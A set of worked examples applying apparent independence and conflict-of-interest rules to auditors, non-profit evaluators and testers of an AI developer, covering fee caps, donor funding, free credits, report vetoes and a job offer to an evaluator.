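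The firm would need a total income of $20 million to become the developer's auditor while still earning $3 million from it. That means raising its other income from $6 million to $17 million, which few specialist firms could do quickly. A levy would be easier, because the developer couldn't withhold the fee and the fee wouldn't count towards the cap.

An unpaid non-profit has a budget of $5 million, of which $3 million comes each year from a donor with $50 million of the developer's shares. The non-profit also receives $1 million of free credits and uses half of them for unrelated research. The developer may veto its report.

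This evaluator takes no fee, but it isn't independent, because one person with a large stake supplies 60% of its cash. The simplest remedy is for the donor to commit the money until at least two years after the report, with no right to withdraw it. Without that commitment, the non-profit would have to raise its other income from $2 million to $9 million to keep the whole grant, not counting the credits.

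The $500,000 in credits for unrelated research count as income from the developer. They make up about 9% of the new $5.5 million total, so the non-profit can keep them if it discloses them. The veto must end, and the developer may request only the permitted redactions. The non-profit could then continue as a third-party evaluator, but it couldn't give a formal audit opinion until the donor supplied 15% or less of its income.

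A university biologist is leading part of a third-party evaluation when the developer offers her a job at three times her salary. She owns no shares and hasn't decided whether to accept.

A tester who is offered a job that creates a conflict of interest must report the offer within two working days and stop work. A colleague without a conflict takes over, reviews everything she did after the job talks began and signs that part of the report. If nobody else understands the tests, she may answer the team's written questions about how she ran them, but she can't help decide whether the model is safe enough. The evaluator must publish this arrangement. Since she won't sign the report, she can take the job without a cooling-off period.

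If she declines, she may return to the evaluation, and the report should mention the offer. If the developer started the talks, it has broken the ban on approaching evaluators and should face a penalty even if she did nothing wrong.

The same offer would matter less if she were a red-teamer looking for ways around the model's safeguards. She could continue after disclosing the offer, because others can reproduce the faults she reports. Her searches that find nothing deserve more suspicion, since she could please her future employer by not looking very hard, so someone else should repeat more than the usual 10% of them.
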